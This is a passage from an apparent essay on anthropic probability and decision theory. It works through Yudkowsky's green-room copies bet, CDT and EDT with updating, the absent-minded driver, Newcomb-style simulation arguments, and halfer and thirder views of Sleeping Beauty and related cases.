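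The sums are right, but the 1/3 is wrong if the reference class holds all the Beauties. A lone Beauty in Room 1 or Room 2 sees that sign half the time. If both coins land heads, a third of the Beauties see it on average, because the one in Room 3 never does. The weights are therefore 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/12 for two heads and (1/4 × 1/2) + (1/4 × 1/2) = 1/4 for the rest, which makes the probability of two heads 1/4. Coupon A is then worth $3.00 and B $3.30, so the two methods agree. The coupons have the same values before anyone tosses the coins.

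The critic gets 1/3 only by leaving the Beauty in Room 3 out of the reference class, although she still has to choose a coupon with the others. SIA odds differ from SSA odds by a factor of the number of people in the reference class, so dividing SIA odds by that number always gives SSA odds. Only dividing by the number of people who share the decision has to do with responsibility. The two divisions give the same result when the reference class is the group that decides.

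Dividing responsibility cancels the update only if the copies who share the decision also share the evidence, or if, as with the coupons, the problem is symmetrical enough that the difference doesn't matter. An updateless agent needs no such condition. Suppose that the copies in red rooms also had a vote, and that all twenty copies were certain to give the same answer whatever they saw. A copy that had seen green would take a twentieth of the responsibility whether the coin landed heads or tails. It would value yes at (9/10 × $12/20) − (1/10 × $52/20), or +$0.28, although a unanimous yes still loses $20 on average.

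### What one copy's yes causes

Causal decision theory is a more principled way to count influence, because a copy that follows it counts only what its own answer changes. Saying yes is worth $5.60 if the others are certain to say yes too, and nothing if one of them is certain to refuse.

Suppose each copy in a green room says yes with probability p, independently of the others. On heads the bet goes ahead with probability p¹⁸, and on tails with probability p². Before the experiment, this policy is worth

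(1/2 × $12 × p¹⁸) − (1/2 × $52 × p²) = 6p¹⁸ − 26p².

A copy that has updated asks what it gains by saying yes for certain instead of no. On heads, which it considers 90% likely, its yes matters only if the seventeen others agree. On tails it matters only if the one other copy agrees. The gain is

(9/10 × $12 × p¹⁷) − (1/10 × $52 × p) = 10.8p¹⁷ − 5.2p.

The slope of the ex ante value with respect to p is 108p¹⁷ − 52p. The copy's gain is exactly one tenth of that for every p, and ten is again the average number of green copies. When p rises slightly, every copy becomes slightly more likely to say yes, and the policy's value changes by the sum of the effects each copy causes. A single copy that has updated calculates the average of those effects.

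| Chance that each copy says yes | Value of the policy beforehand | A copy's gain from saying yes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $0 |
| 0.5 | −$6.50 | −$2.60 |
| 0.9 | −$20.16 | −$2.88 |
| 0.955 | −$21.09 | about $0 |
| 0.98 | −$20.80 | +$2.56 |
| 1 | −$20.00 | +$5.60 |

It is stable for all the copies to refuse and also for all of them to accept. If they all refuse, none can gain by accepting, and a copy that thinks the others might occasionally accept does better by refusing. If they all accept, none can gain by refusing. The better choice switches from refusing to accepting when the others' probability of accepting, p, reaches about 0.955, where a copy is indifferent. If every copy accepts with that probability, the expected loss is about $21.09, the largest under any available policy.

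Updating doesn't force causal copies to accept the losing bet, but it doesn't stop them either. A unanimous yes survives because it is better than any policy close to it. If all the copies become slightly less likely to say yes, their expected winnings on heads, where a single refusal among eighteen cancels the bet, fall by more than their expected losses on tails. In Neal's version with urns, one planned refusal costs the group $2.80, which is the same effect for one person. Multiplied by twenty people, it gives $56, the slope of the ex ante value at p = 1.

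A unanimous yes is fragile, though, because on heads a copy needs seventeen others to agree, and even small doubts about each of them add up quickly. A copy will refuse if it thinks each of the others has more than about a 4.5% chance of refusing. A copy that remembers planning to refuse will have much larger doubts.

Yudkowsky expected competent causal agents to coordinate on yes, and declined "to be responsible for the stupidity of causal decision agents" if they couldn't. But in the game he compared the bet to, one result is better for everybody both before and after they start playing. In the bet, the two stable answers, no and yes, are worth $0 and −$20 to the agent that makes the plan. The $5.60 that makes yes look better comes from crediting each copy with the agreement of all the others, and a CDT agent has no reason to rank the answers by that figure. It also can't choose between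 them by acting, because it can only respond to the one it expects.

Causal copies can also keep refusing a good bet. Suppose the joint bet wins $52 on heads and loses $12 on tails, so a unanimous yes is worth +$20 beforehand. If each copy says yes with probability p, a copy's expected gain from saying yes is 46.8p¹⁷ − 1.2p, which is negative for any p between 0 and about 0.795. Copies that initially expect a p in this range will refuse, and no copy can fix this by changing only its own answer. The remedy in both cases is to agree on the better answer before the copying.

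### When each copy has a bet of its own

Updating looks dangerous partly because of how the joint bet pays out. A copy that kept its credence at 50% would refuse the dollar bet under CDT or EDT, whatever it expected the other copies to do, unless it was sure its answer made no difference. The result changes if the experimenter settles a separate bet with each green copy.

Let each green copy win $1 on heads or lose $20 on tails, and suppose that they all care about the total. Before the experiment, the policy of accepting is worth

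(1/2 × 18 × $1) − (1/2 × 2 × $20) = −$11.

A copy that has updated and follows CDT counts only its own bet. Accepting is worth (9/10 × $1) − (1/10 × $20), or −$1.10, and it refuses. A copy that has updated and follows EDT also counts the bets that the others will accept if it does:

(9/10 × 18 × $1) − (1/10 × 2 × $20) = +$12.20.

It accepts, against the plan.

If the loss on tails is reduced to $5, the policy is worth +$4 beforehand. Accepting is then worth +$0.40 to a CDT agent that has updated, which agrees with the plan. A CDT agent whose credence has stayed at 50% values accepting at (1/2 × $1) − (1/2 × $5), or −$2, so it turns down a bet that its earlier self wanted it to take.

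| Separate bet for each copy | Beforehand | CDT at 90% | EDT at 90% | CDT at 50% | EDT at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win $1 or lose $20 | −$11 | −$1.10 | +$12.20 | −$9.50 | −$11 |
| Win $1 or lose $5 | +$4 | +$0.40 | +$15.20 | −$2 | +$4 |

EDT at 90% goes wrong because it counts the copies twice. Heads produces nine times as many green copies as tails, so the update raises the odds of heads to nine to one. EDT then counts this ratio again by adding up eighteen winning bets if the coin landed heads and only two losing bets if it landed tails. CDT at 50% doesn't count the ratio at all. The other two combinations count it once, CDT at 90% through the credence and EDT at 50% through the total.

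The paperclip version removed the double counting that Yudkowsky had suspected, since nobody adds up eighteen prizes. But a green copy's reasoning still includes the paperclip eighteen times, because if the coin landed heads, that copy could be any of eighteen, and each of them treats the whole paperclip as its own doing.

*Outlawing Anthropics* proposes to dissolve the problem by keeping the credence at 50%. Two commenters on the essay argued over a separate bet that wins 1 on heads or loses 3 on tails. One, criticizing the essay, pointed out that an agent with a credence of 50% would refuse the bet, although beforehand it would have wanted green copies to accept. The other, defending the essay, replied that a copy that cares about all the others and knows they will answer as it does would accept even at 50%, because accepting wins eighteen times on heads and loses only twice on tails. The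 critic's argument is correct for CDT, and the defender's is correct for EDT.

The critic next objected that this copy acts as though heads were 90% likely, "but in a convoluted manner", and that it seemed strange for altruism to affect a purely local bet. The objection has some force, because a copy that cares only about its own winnings and has a credence of 50% in heads refuses the bet. The defender conceded that if the original person might wake up in any of the twenty rooms and cares only about himself, he would want beforehand to accept on seeing green but would then refuse. If this person instead updates and uses CDT, he values his own bet at +0.6 in the green room and accepts, as he wanted to beforehand.

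None of this proves that an agent must combine the update with CDT. Someone who thinks that EDT is the right theory of choice and that 90% is the right credence can reply that each has its own support. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* distinguishes between arguing that an update makes no sense as a response to evidence and arguing that it works badly with EDT. Its author has some sympathy for the first argument but not the second. The arithmetic shows that the reversal comes from combining the update with EDT, so the reversal alone doesn't establish which of the two to give up.

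### The absent-minded driver

Economists had already studied a problem with the same structure. Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997) describes a man in a bar planning his drive home. To get home, he has to leave the highway at the second exit, which is worth 4. The first exit leads into a disastrous area, worth 0. If he misses both, he spends the night in a motel, worth 1. He is absent-minded, and when he reaches an exit he can't tell which one it is or remember whether he has already passed one.

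If he can't randomise, he has to do the same thing at both intersections. Always exiting is worth 0 and always continuing is worth 1, so he plans to continue. Then he reaches an intersection. He knows that his plan takes him through both, so he gives each a probability of 1/2. Exiting now seems to be worth (1/2 × 0) + (1/2 × 4) = 2, so he now wants to exit. His preferences over outcomes haven't changed, and he has learned nothing unexpected, since he was certain to reach an intersection.

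He can do better by tossing a suitably weighted coin at each intersection. If he continues with probability p, he reaches the second exit and takes it with probability p(1 − p), and he reaches the motel with probability p². The plan is worth

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²,

which is highest when p is 2/3. It is then worth 4/3.

At an intersection, he has to work out where he is. If he made this drive many times, he would pass the first intersection every time and the second on two drives in three, so 3/5 of his arrivals would be at the first. This way of forming beliefs counts arrivals, as a thirder counts wakings in the Sleeping Beauty problem and as the 90% counts copies in green rooms. Suppose he now treats his choice as settling what he does at both intersections. Continuing with probability p seems to be worth

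3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p),

which is highest when p is 1/3. He wants to abandon the 2/3 he planned. If he adjusts his beliefs to fit each new plan, the only value he won't want to change is 4/9, so he exits with probability 5/9, which is worth only about 1.19. Like the copies who follow EDT with the update, he counts the second intersection once in his beliefs and again in what he takes his choice to control.

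Now suppose he treats his choice as determining only what he does at this intersection, and expects to continue with probability 2/3 at the other. Exiting is worth (3/5 × 0) + (2/5 × 4) = 8/5. Continuing at the first intersection has an expected payoff of (1/3 × 4) + (2/3 × 1) = 2, and continuing at the second gives him 1, so continuing is also worth (3/5 × 2) + (2/5 × 1) = 8/5. Since the two options are equal, he has no reason to abandon the coin toss he planned.

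This result depends on the belief of 3/5. Piccione and Rubinstein also consider a rule that first fixes the probability of each complete drive, then divides it equally among the intersections on that drive. This rule is a form of halving and would give heads a probability of 50% in a green room. It gives the driver a 2/3 probability of being at the first intersection. Exiting is then worth 4/3 and continuing 5/3, so he would want to continue every time, again departing from the best plan.

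They prove that the driver's case is typical. In any finite problem with a single decision-maker who forgets things, he has no reason to depart from the best plan if he counts arrivals and treats his choices on other occasions as fixed, so CDT with the update never has to reject that plan. But he may also have no reason to depart from a worse plan. In another of their examples, the payoff depends on two successive choices, and the agent forgets the first before making the second. He can have no reason to depart from a bad pair of choices because changing either one alone doesn't improve the payoff. The same is true of a unanimous yes in the green rooms.

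#### Whether to treat one's other choices as fixed

The result assumes that the driver can change his action at the current intersection without changing it at the other, which is hard to defend when he will face exactly the same situation twice. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), a reply to comments on their first paper, Piccione and Rubinstein report that Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry considered this the only correct approach. The three argued that the driver can determine his action only at the intersection where he is, and that controlling the other would take wizardry. Piccione and Rubinstein asked in response what "mysterious psychic process" leads him to believe that a change of mind now is a one-off event and no evidence about his later behaviour, when identical circumstances will come up again. They thought both ways of reasoning had some appeal but neither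 was valid in every case.

This objection is stronger for the copies than for the driver, because there are up to eighteen of them and they reason identically. If one copy decides to say yes, it should hardly expect the others to keep saying no. A follower of CDT can agree that the others will do the same and still deny that this correlation should count in the value of the act. Holding the others' answers fixed tests whether a plan gives any one copy a reason to depart from it, and a copy can apply this test without believing that it might depart alone.

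Aumann, Hart and Perry also replied to the worry that a stable plan can be a bad one. They said that because the driver is absent-minded, he can coordinate with himself only at the planning stage, before he sets out. On this view, the copies' earlier self chooses between yes and no for all of them, and each copy then only has to check that it has no reason to deviate. The copies in the rooms had a planning stage, and their earlier self chose no. The people in Bostrom's Incubator had no planning stage, because they exist only because the machine made them, and CDT gives them no way to choose between two stable answers.

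Itzhak Gilboa went further by removing the planning stage and treating the driver as two agents, each equally likely to act first and each taking the other's behaviour as given. If the agents must behave alike, the only equilibrium is for both to follow the best plan. Without that requirement, there is another equilibrium in which one agent always exits and the other always continues, with an expected payoff of 2. No plan made in the bar can achieve that, because the driver cannot tell the two agents apart.

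In another test proposed by Piccione and Rubinstein, the driver runs a program at each intersection to decide what to do. After the program gives its output, he can replace it for the rest of the journey with one that continues with probability p* at any intersection. They point out that he will sometimes want to replace the original program even if it uses the best plan. With p* = 1/3, replacing it seems to be worth (3/5 × 1) + (2/5 × 3) = 1.8, while keeping it is worth only 1.6.

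The offer to replace the program is a new option that the plan made in the bar didn't allow for. This is why an agent that updates and follows CDT seems to want to rewrite itself, as if the reversal had returned. Suppose the driver knew about the offer in advance. If he accepts with probability q whenever the program prompts him, his expected payoff is 4/3 + q/3 − 2q²/3. The best plan is to accept with probability 1/4, which raises his expected payoff from about 1.33 to 1.375. When he follows this plan, accepting and declining are each worth 5/3 to him at an intersection, so he has no reason to depart from it.

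### Best plans and stable plans

Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, give the general relation between a copy's gain and the slope of the plan's value. An information set is a group of situations an agent can't tell apart. If the agent becomes slightly more likely to take a certain action there, the plan's value changes at a rate equal to the average number of times the agent reaches the set, multiplied by the action's value under CDT for an agent that counts arrivals. In the green rooms the average number of visits is always ten. For the driver it is 1 + p, because he is certain to reach the first intersection and reaches the second with probability p.

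This answers part of the objection about identical copies. The causal calculation assumes that one copy departs from the plan while the rest follow it, which may be unrealistic. But multiplying its result by the number of visits correctly gives the effect of every copy shifting slightly in the same direction. Someone who insists that the copies move together can therefore also use the calculation for small shifts. It fails for large ones, such as a jump from a unanimous no to a unanimous yes.

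A plan is stable for an agent that updates and follows CDT exactly when no small permitted change would improve it to first order. Mathematicians call such plans Karush–Kuhn–Tucker points. They include the best plan, plans that are only better than nearby ones, and even some plans that nearby ones would beat. In one of the paper's examples, a player who can't distinguish her first visit from her second gets a payoff of 5 if she chooses left on the first, right on the second, and then makes a suitable final choice. If she always chooses centre, she gets nothing, and no single change of action helps her. She would gain by shifting some probability to both left and right, but because she needs both changes, the gain from a small shift of size ε grows only with ε², and a causal comparison doesn't detect it.

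Tewolde and colleagues compare this with EDT combined with a halving rule that gives heads 50% in a green room. In their framework, when such an agent changes its behaviour at an information set, the change applies to every visit. Every best plan is stable for this agent, and every plan that is stable for it is also stable for CDT with the update, but neither converse holds. In the dollar bet, the unanimous no is the only stable plan for EDT with halving. CDT with the update therefore allows some bad plans that EDT with halving excludes. But EDT with halving can also get stuck on a plan that isn't the best, as in the example with left and right, where it can settle on a plan worth 1 when the best is worth 5/4, because improving the plan would require changes at two different information sets.

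Finding all the stable plans and picking the best is easy when there are two possible answers, but Tewolde and colleagues prove that it is hard in general. Deciding whether a causal agent has any stable plan worth at least a given amount is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for every such problem would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems for which none has been found in decades. Finding the best plan outright is also NP-hard. Finding one approximately stable causal plan belongs, under a technical condition, to a class called CLS that computer scientists believe to be easier, and an agent can look for such a plan by improving its current one in small steps.

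Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues compare the three tasks in *Imperfect-Recall Games*. If the answer has to be extremely precise, finding a stable plan is probably somewhat harder for the halving version of EDT than for CDT. If a rougher answer will do, efficient methods exist for both, though the proof for EDT assumes a fixed number of actions at each information set. Finding out how good the best plan is remains hard even when a rough answer is enough. An agent with limited computing power may therefore be unable to find the best plan in advance, which gives it a practical reason to check choices one at a time. But for the same reason, it can't always be sure that the stable plan it has found is any good.

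### Agents that someone has predicted

In Newcomb's problem, an agent's choice matches a prediction instead of a copy's choice, as in the problems above. The agent can take both a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box, or only the opaque one. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. An agent that follows CDT takes both boxes because its choice can't change their contents, and it usually gets $1,000. An agent choosing a policy before the prediction would prefer to take only the opaque box and get the million.

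Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, study a way for CDT to recommend one box. Perhaps the predictor works by simulating the agent. An agent looking at the boxes can't then tell whether it is the real one or the simulation, and if it is the simulation, its choice causes the predictor to fill the box. With a credence of 1/2 in each, taking one box is better by

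(1/2 × $1,000,000) − (1/2 × $1,000) = $499,500.

This is half of the $999,000 advantage that taking one box has beforehand, and the agent faces the choice twice. The plan and the causal gain are related in the same way as in the green rooms case.

How the agent forms its beliefs can affect its choice when the predictor is imperfect. Cooper and colleagues model a predictor that is right three times in four as tossing a coin. On tails it simulates the agent and acts on the result, and on heads it decides at random whether to fill the opaque box. The agent faces the choice once on heads and twice on tails, as in the Sleeping Beauty problem. A thirder gives a probability of 1/3 to being the simulation, and a halfer gives it 1/4. With $1,000 in the transparent box, both take only the opaque one. If the transparent box holds $400,000 instead, taking one box is worth $750,000 on average, and taking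 both is worth $250,000 + $400,000 = $650,000. The thirder calculates that taking one box is better by (1/3 × $1,000,000) − (2/3 × $400,000), or about $66,700. The halfer calculates that it is worse by (3/4 × $400,000) − (1/4 × $1,000,000), or $50,000, and so takes both and does worse on average.

More complicated dependence requires more simulations. In another of their examples, Dorothea faces a Prisoner's Dilemma with her twin Theodora, who will choose twice without remembering the first time. Theodora tends to act as Dorothea does, but is more indecisive. In one version, Dorothea can represent each of Theodora's choices as if Theodora ran three simulations of Dorothea and usually did what most of them did. That makes six simulations and one real Dorothea, so she gives a probability of 1/7 to being the real one.

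The 1/7 is hard to take as an ordinary belief, because Dorothea has no evidence that her sister contains six simulations of her. She needs that assumption to make CDT recommend the plan that was best beforehand. The copies in green rooms, by contrast, know that the other copies exist, and people who draw marbles would reach 90% by the same reasoning without any copying. To justify the assumption, Cooper and colleagues suggest that whether an agent identifies with something should depend only on how that thing behaves or functions, so a prediction that is certain to match the agent's action might count as a copy of the agent. A reader who rejects this can accept everything about the green rooms and still think that a predictor who studied the agent's DNA gives the agent no reason to doubt who it is.

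Cooper and colleagues show that some version of the approach works as long as the other party's behaviour varies continuously with the agent's policy, and they construct more exact versions for smoother dependence. If the dependence has jumps, as it might with a predictor who fills the box only when the agent is more than 50% likely to take only one box, then in some problems no reasonable theory of self-locating belief makes CDT compatible with the best plan. The agent must also be able to randomise, and the choices that depend on its policy must be statistically independent given the policies. Even when all these conditions hold, CDT may accept several policies, and the best one is only guaranteed to be among them.

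## Holding that there is nothing to update on

Followers of CDT can refuse the room bet because they hold the other copies' answers fixed. That may seem artificial when the copies think identically and so must answer alike. One can instead keep EDT, still choose by expected value, and dispute the 90% on the grounds that a copy that sees green walls has learned nothing about the coin.

If the coin lands heads, eighteen of the twenty people see green walls, and if it lands tails, two do. In both cases someone has exactly the experience you are having now, and you knew before you went to sleep that someone would. So opening your eyes rules out no possible world and makes none of them less likely. You do learn that you are one of the people in green rooms, but a physicist's list of every particle in all twenty rooms would be complete without an entry saying which copy was you. The experimenter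 made twenty people, some of whom were certain to see green, and held no lottery to decide which body you would end up in.

If this view is right, you should condition on the fact that someone has exactly your experience, but not on the fact that this person is you. SSA with the minimal reference class is equivalent to this rule and keeps the probability of heads at 50%. A copy that follows EDT then values saying yes at −$20, as its earlier self did, so it refuses.

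The two figures agree because the rule discards only worlds in which nobody has your experience, and in those worlds nobody acts on the answer you are choosing. The same reasoning applies if the experimenter paints each room by a separate random draw, with a 9/10 chance of green on heads and 1/10 on tails. On tails there is then a 12% chance that no room is green, so a copy that sees green raises its credence in heads to about 53%. This small update drops only cases in which there was nobody to offer the bet to, so the copy still ranks yes and no as the plan did.

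If the reasoning about the physicist's list is sound, the copy's credence should be 50% even if nobody offers it a bet. Unlike Yudkowsky's argument, this response would then have support that doesn't depend on wanting to avoid losing bets. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* expresses some sympathy for arguments of this kind in connection with the minimal reference class.

The rule also gives a sensible answer in the marble case. The twenty people who draw marbles have different names and memories, so the chance that someone with exactly your memories draws green is 18/20 on heads and 2/20 on tails. You should therefore be 90% confident of heads when you draw green, as everyone agrees. But ordinary people who follow EDT then still reverse their plan, because anyone with a green marble values a unanimous yes at +$5.60. This response therefore prevents the reversal only for perfect copies,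 at best.

### Two events with different probabilities

A pseudonymous writer on LessWrong offers a version that covers the marbles too. Ape in the coat (2023), in *Anthropical Paradoxes are Paradoxes of Probability Theory*, distinguishes the event that I see green from the event that anyone does:

P(heads | I see green) = 9/10

P(heads | anyone sees green) = (1 × 1/2) / 1 = 1/2.

The joint bet depends on what the people who see green say, and there will be such people however the coin lands. The essay defines a "decider" as a person who sees green, so a decider has nothing to update on. It concludes that 1/2 is the probability to use for the bet, although 9/10 is the right answer for someone who asks how likely heads is.

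*Anthropical Paradoxes are Paradoxes of Probability Theory* adds a second bet to show that both numbers have a use. Each copy guesses how the coin landed and personally wins $10 if right or loses $10 if wrong. A copy in a green room values guessing heads at (9/10 × $10) − (1/10 × $10), or +$8, so it guesses heads, but it still rejects the joint bet. If all twenty copies guess by the colour of their walls, eighteen are right in every run, and together they make $160. A copy that used 50% for both bets would have no reason to guess by colour, and one that used 90% for both would accept the joint bet.

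The distinction also explains the suggestion that the deciders in the donation problem learn nothing as a group. Learning "I am a decider" raises the probability of tails to 90%, but "there is at least one decider" is true whether the coin lands heads or tails, so learning it leaves the probability at 50%, and nay remains the better answer.

These calculations give the right answers, but they require one person to have two credences about how the same coin landed, which is harder to accept. Anyone who knows that she sees green also knows that someone does, and ordinarily she should condition on everything she knows. The essay replies that "I" and "a decider" are different entities, even when they are the same person. It compares them to two visitors, one taken to a random room and the other to a room chosen in advance, who can have different estimates even if they meet.

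But the visitors can disagree only until they share what they know. Suppose a guide takes one of them to a random one of the twenty rooms and the other to a random green room. The chance that they meet is 18/20 × 1/18 on heads and 2/20 × 1/2 on tails, or 1/20 either way. Meeting in a green room is therefore no evidence about the coin, and once they know how each of them got there, both should say 50%. Under the unanimity rule, the experimenter doesn't single out one green copy, so a copy in a green room has no such second visitor to share information with.

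The argument still gives a correct way to value the policy, using the probabilities from before anyone looked. An updateless agent does the same calculation. The argument doesn't support a credence of 50%, and it isn't presented as doing so.

### Expected accuracy after copying

A defender of 50% might look for stronger support from philosophers who defend 1/2 in the Sleeping Beauty problem. One of the most careful defences is *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality* (Schwarz 2025). Schwarz asks which updating method Beauty should expect, on Sunday, to make her beliefs most accurate. The measure of accuracy must be strictly proper, meaning that anyone with definite probabilities expects those probabilities to score better than any others. In ordinary cases this standard favours conditioning on the evidence.

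Beauty's case is unusual because on tails she will have her new credence twice, on Monday and on Tuesday. Schwarz averages the two scores. The heads waking gets a weight of 1/2 and each of the two tails wakings gets 1/4, so the best credence in heads is 1/2. If the two scores were added instead, all three wakings would have equal weight and the best credence would be 1/3.

Schwarz prefers the average because of cases like Fred's. Fred lives on a planet called Sunday, which has moons called Monday and Tuesday. Tonight a machine will teleport him to Monday and, if a coin lands tails, will make another copy of him on Tuesday. Adding up the scores would give Fred a credence of 2/3 in tails when he wakes up. The same method implies that someone undecided between a physics on which people constantly split and one on which they don't should grow more and more confident of the first without any new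 evidence, which Schwarz thinks can't be right.

Unlike most halfers, he accepts that Beauty's evidence, taken by itself, supports heads only to degree 1/3. But he holds that what it is rational to believe depends on earlier beliefs as well as present evidence.

Schwarz (2025) defends this view more generally in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*. Suppose you find a lump that may be cancer, and you have a hundred copies of yourself made, identical except that their lumps are harmless. If your beliefs followed your evidence alone, you would conclude that you were probably one of the copies and stop worrying. Schwarz objects that nobody should be able to get rid of an unwelcome belief this way.

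Schwarz's Fission Gamble is closer to the green room case. A coin has a 99% chance of landing heads. On heads, you wake up in one of a hundred identical-looking rooms, and 99 copies of your friend Pedro wake up in the others. On tails, 99 copies of you and one Pedro wake up in the rooms. If you weighted each outcome by the number of people you might be, heads (0.99 × 1) and tails (0.01 × 99) would have equal weight, and your credence in heads would fall to 50%. Schwarz says it should stay at 99%, because you already knew you would experience waking in such a room.

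Seeing green walls is different. You didn't know you would see them, and Schwarz's own method makes them evidence. Twenty copies wake up whichever way the coin lands, so each copy's accuracy has a weight of 1/20 × 1/2, or 1/40. The green copies have a total weight of 18/40 on heads and 2/40 on tails, and the most accurate credence for a copy that sees green is therefore 90%. (Beauty does something similar in his account when she learns that it is Monday, and raises her credence in heads from 1/2 to 2/3.)

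Averaging over only the green copies in each run would give 50%, as it did for the updateless agent rewarded for accuracy. But each green copy would then have a weight of 1/36 on heads and 1/4 on tails, and there is no obvious reason why an accurate belief should matter nine times as much when fewer other copies have green walls.

The update is also unlike the trick for curing cancer fears. If every copy updates on its walls, the average credence in heads among the twenty is 82% if the coin lands heads and 18% if it lands tails. These average to 50%, so you can't make yourself expect heads by having rooms painted green. Schwarz's arguments give good reason not to change your mind about a coin merely because someone copied you, but here the copies update on the color of their walls.

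### A thousand patterns

The case for 50% depends on using the minimal reference class, which does give that figure. *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (Neal, 2006) proposes a closely related rule, full non-indexical conditioning, to replace both SSA and SIA. Under this rule, you condition on the existence of someone with all your memories, including the trivial ones.

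Neal insists on conditioning on every detail because leaving some out can give wrong answers. Suppose an experiment has between one and twenty subjects, with each number equally likely. Every subject flips a coin three times, and you get heads, tails, tails. If you condition only on some subject having recorded that sequence, the probability of twenty subjects rises from 5% to 6.9% and the probability of one subject falls to 0.9%. But your particular sequence shouldn't affect the probabilities, since you had to get some sequence. They should instead be about 9.5% and 0.5%, because the experimenters were twenty times as likely to recruit you with twenty subjects as with one. Conditioning on all your memories gives those figures, because every extra recruit is another chance for the person with exactly your memories to take part.

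The same test causes trouble in the green room. Suppose that each copy also sees one of 1,000 patterns on a card, picked at random and independently of everything else. The patterns have nothing to do with the coin. The chance that at least one green copy sees your pattern is

heads: 1 − (999/1000)¹⁸ ≈ 0.0178

tails: 1 − (999/1000)² ≈ 0.0020.

If you condition on the existence of someone who sees green walls and this pattern, your credence in heads is 0.0178 / (0.0178 + 0.0020), or about 90%. The minimal reference class gives the same answer, since it now contains only copies who see green walls and this pattern, and is empty in most worlds.

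| Possible patterns | Chance that a green copy sees yours, on heads | The same chance on tails | Credence in heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | almost 1 | 0.75 | 57% |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.19 | 82% |
| 100 | 0.165 | 0.020 | 89% |
| 1,000 | 0.0178 | 0.0020 | 90% |

So the copies stay at 50% only if their experiences are exactly alike. Real copies would differ within seconds, because one would have an itch and another would hear a pipe knock. Ten patterns are enough to bring the reversal back. If a green copy expects all the others to answer as it does whatever their cards show, it values saying yes to the dollar bet at about +$0.31 with ten patterns and +$5.55 with a thousand. If it expects its answer to settle only the answers of copies with its own pattern, it is in nearly the same position as a follower of CDT, for whom both answers are stable.

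A copy that has seen its walls but hasn't turned over its card assigns heads a probability of 50%, and it knows that this will rise to 90% whatever the card shows. *Paradoxes in all anthropic probabilities* describes this predictable drift. The drift is an objection to the initial 50% as much as to the final 90%, because if no card could count against heads, it is odd to wait for one before being confident.

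A defender can reply that Yudkowsky stipulated copies that differ only in the colour of their walls, so adding the cards makes it a different case. Neal's position doesn't support this reply. He advises against relying on cases in which several observers have exactly the same memories, and warns that extreme thought experiments have produced false paradoxes in other fields. His rule gives about 90% for a case he would be willing to consider. If 50% is correct only for perfect copies, then Yudkowsky's argument still applies when the copies differ by as little as a speck of dust on each card.

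Another reply defines the reference class by colour and ignores the patterns. Among people in green rooms, the expected share who see your pattern is 1/1000 whether the coin lands heads or tails, so seeing it isn't evidence about the coin and you stay at 50%. This version is robust, but nothing about the coin explains why the class should be defined by colour alone when you see both the walls and the card. Colour stands out because the experimenter gives the vote to copies in green rooms. Neal objects that if a choice of reference class reflects anything, it reflects an ethical judgement, and so shouldn't affect beliefs about facts. Restricting the class to green-holders in the same way would also keep people with green marbles at 50%.

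Schwarz's averaging passes this test without a special choice of class. Michael Titelbaum's Technicolor Beauty sees a coloured paper when she wakes, and on tails she sees a different colour each day. On Neal's rule, seeing the colour lowers her credence in heads to 1/3, because on tails she was certain to see it on one of the days, while on heads she had only an even chance of seeing it. Schwarz notes that his method keeps her credence at 1/2. On his method, the cards in the green room would also leave the credence unchanged for the same reason, but there it would stay at 90%.

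### Waking in the dark

Defenders of SIA devote much of their effort to criticizing SSA, but most of their arguments don't apply to SSA with the minimal reference class, which excludes people whose experience is unlike yours. Defenders typically add a great many such people to a scenario and show that SSA then lets you draw absurd conclusions from not being one of them.

One of their objections does apply, though. The minimal class treats you as someone who had to have this experience in any world where anybody has it. In the rooms example, this means supposing that if the coin had landed tails, you would have been one of the two copies in green rooms and not one of the eighteen in red. Someone who wins a raffle doesn't reason like this. She knows that somebody was bound to win, but her own win is still better evidence for eighteen prizes than for two. *Anthropical Paradoxes are Paradoxes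 of Probability Theory* makes the related point that if "I" means a person who was always going to see green, there is no update and no paradox, so the interesting case is a person who might have seen red.

The defender of 50% will answer that a raffle has a draw and the rooms don't. An argument about Sleeping Beauty helps here because it replaces the draw with ordinary uncertainty. Ackermans (2024), in *Sleeping Beauty*, imagines a Lucid Beauty who has a dream on both Monday and Tuesday mornings, however the coin lands. She knows that she is dreaming and remembers the rules of the experiment, but she can't tell which day it is. In the dream she gives heads and Monday a probability of 1/2 each and treats them as independent, so each combination of coin and day has a probability of 1/4. Then the researchers wake her. That rules out Tuesday after heads, because on that day they let her sleep.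 Three equally likely combinations remain, and only one includes heads, so her probability of heads is now 1/3.

Ackermans argues that this is ordinary conditioning, even though "the researchers wake me today" is self-locating. Self-locating beliefs cause trouble when their truth changes over time, as with "it is noon", or when someone can't tell whether a sentence still refers to the same thing. Lucid Beauty has neither problem, because "today" refers to the whole day. The proposition she wonders about in the dream is the same one she learns is true a few hours later. The original Beauty has no dream, but Ackermans thinks that her final evidence is relevantly the same.

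Halfers can dispute that last step. Schwarz answers a similar argument by pointing out that in such variants Beauty's beliefs occur twice however the coin lands, while in the original they occur twice only on tails. He accepts 1/3 in the variant and keeps 1/2 in the original.

The argument is stronger in the rooms than in its original setting, because twenty copies exist in either case and Schwarz's answer isn't available. Suppose the copies wake up in the dark and the lights come on a minute later. In the dark, every rule considered here puts heads at 50%. Each copy can wonder what colour its walls are and, with no other information, should put its own chance of green at 18/20 if the coin landed heads and 2/20 if it landed tails. When the lights come on and the copy sees green, conditioning with those figures raises heads to 90%, the same answer SSA gives with all twenty copies in the reference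 class. "My walls are green" keeps the same truth value throughout, and the copy keeps track of which room it means.

Someone who uses the minimal reference class agrees with every figure in the dark, because all twenty copies then have the same experience and belong to the class. Once the lights are on, the class shrinks to the green copies, and the rule gives heads a probability of 50%. So the rule does give up conditioning in the sense that matters to the copy. In the dark, the copy judged that green walls would make heads nine times as likely as tails, but after seeing that its walls are green, it still gives heads 50%.

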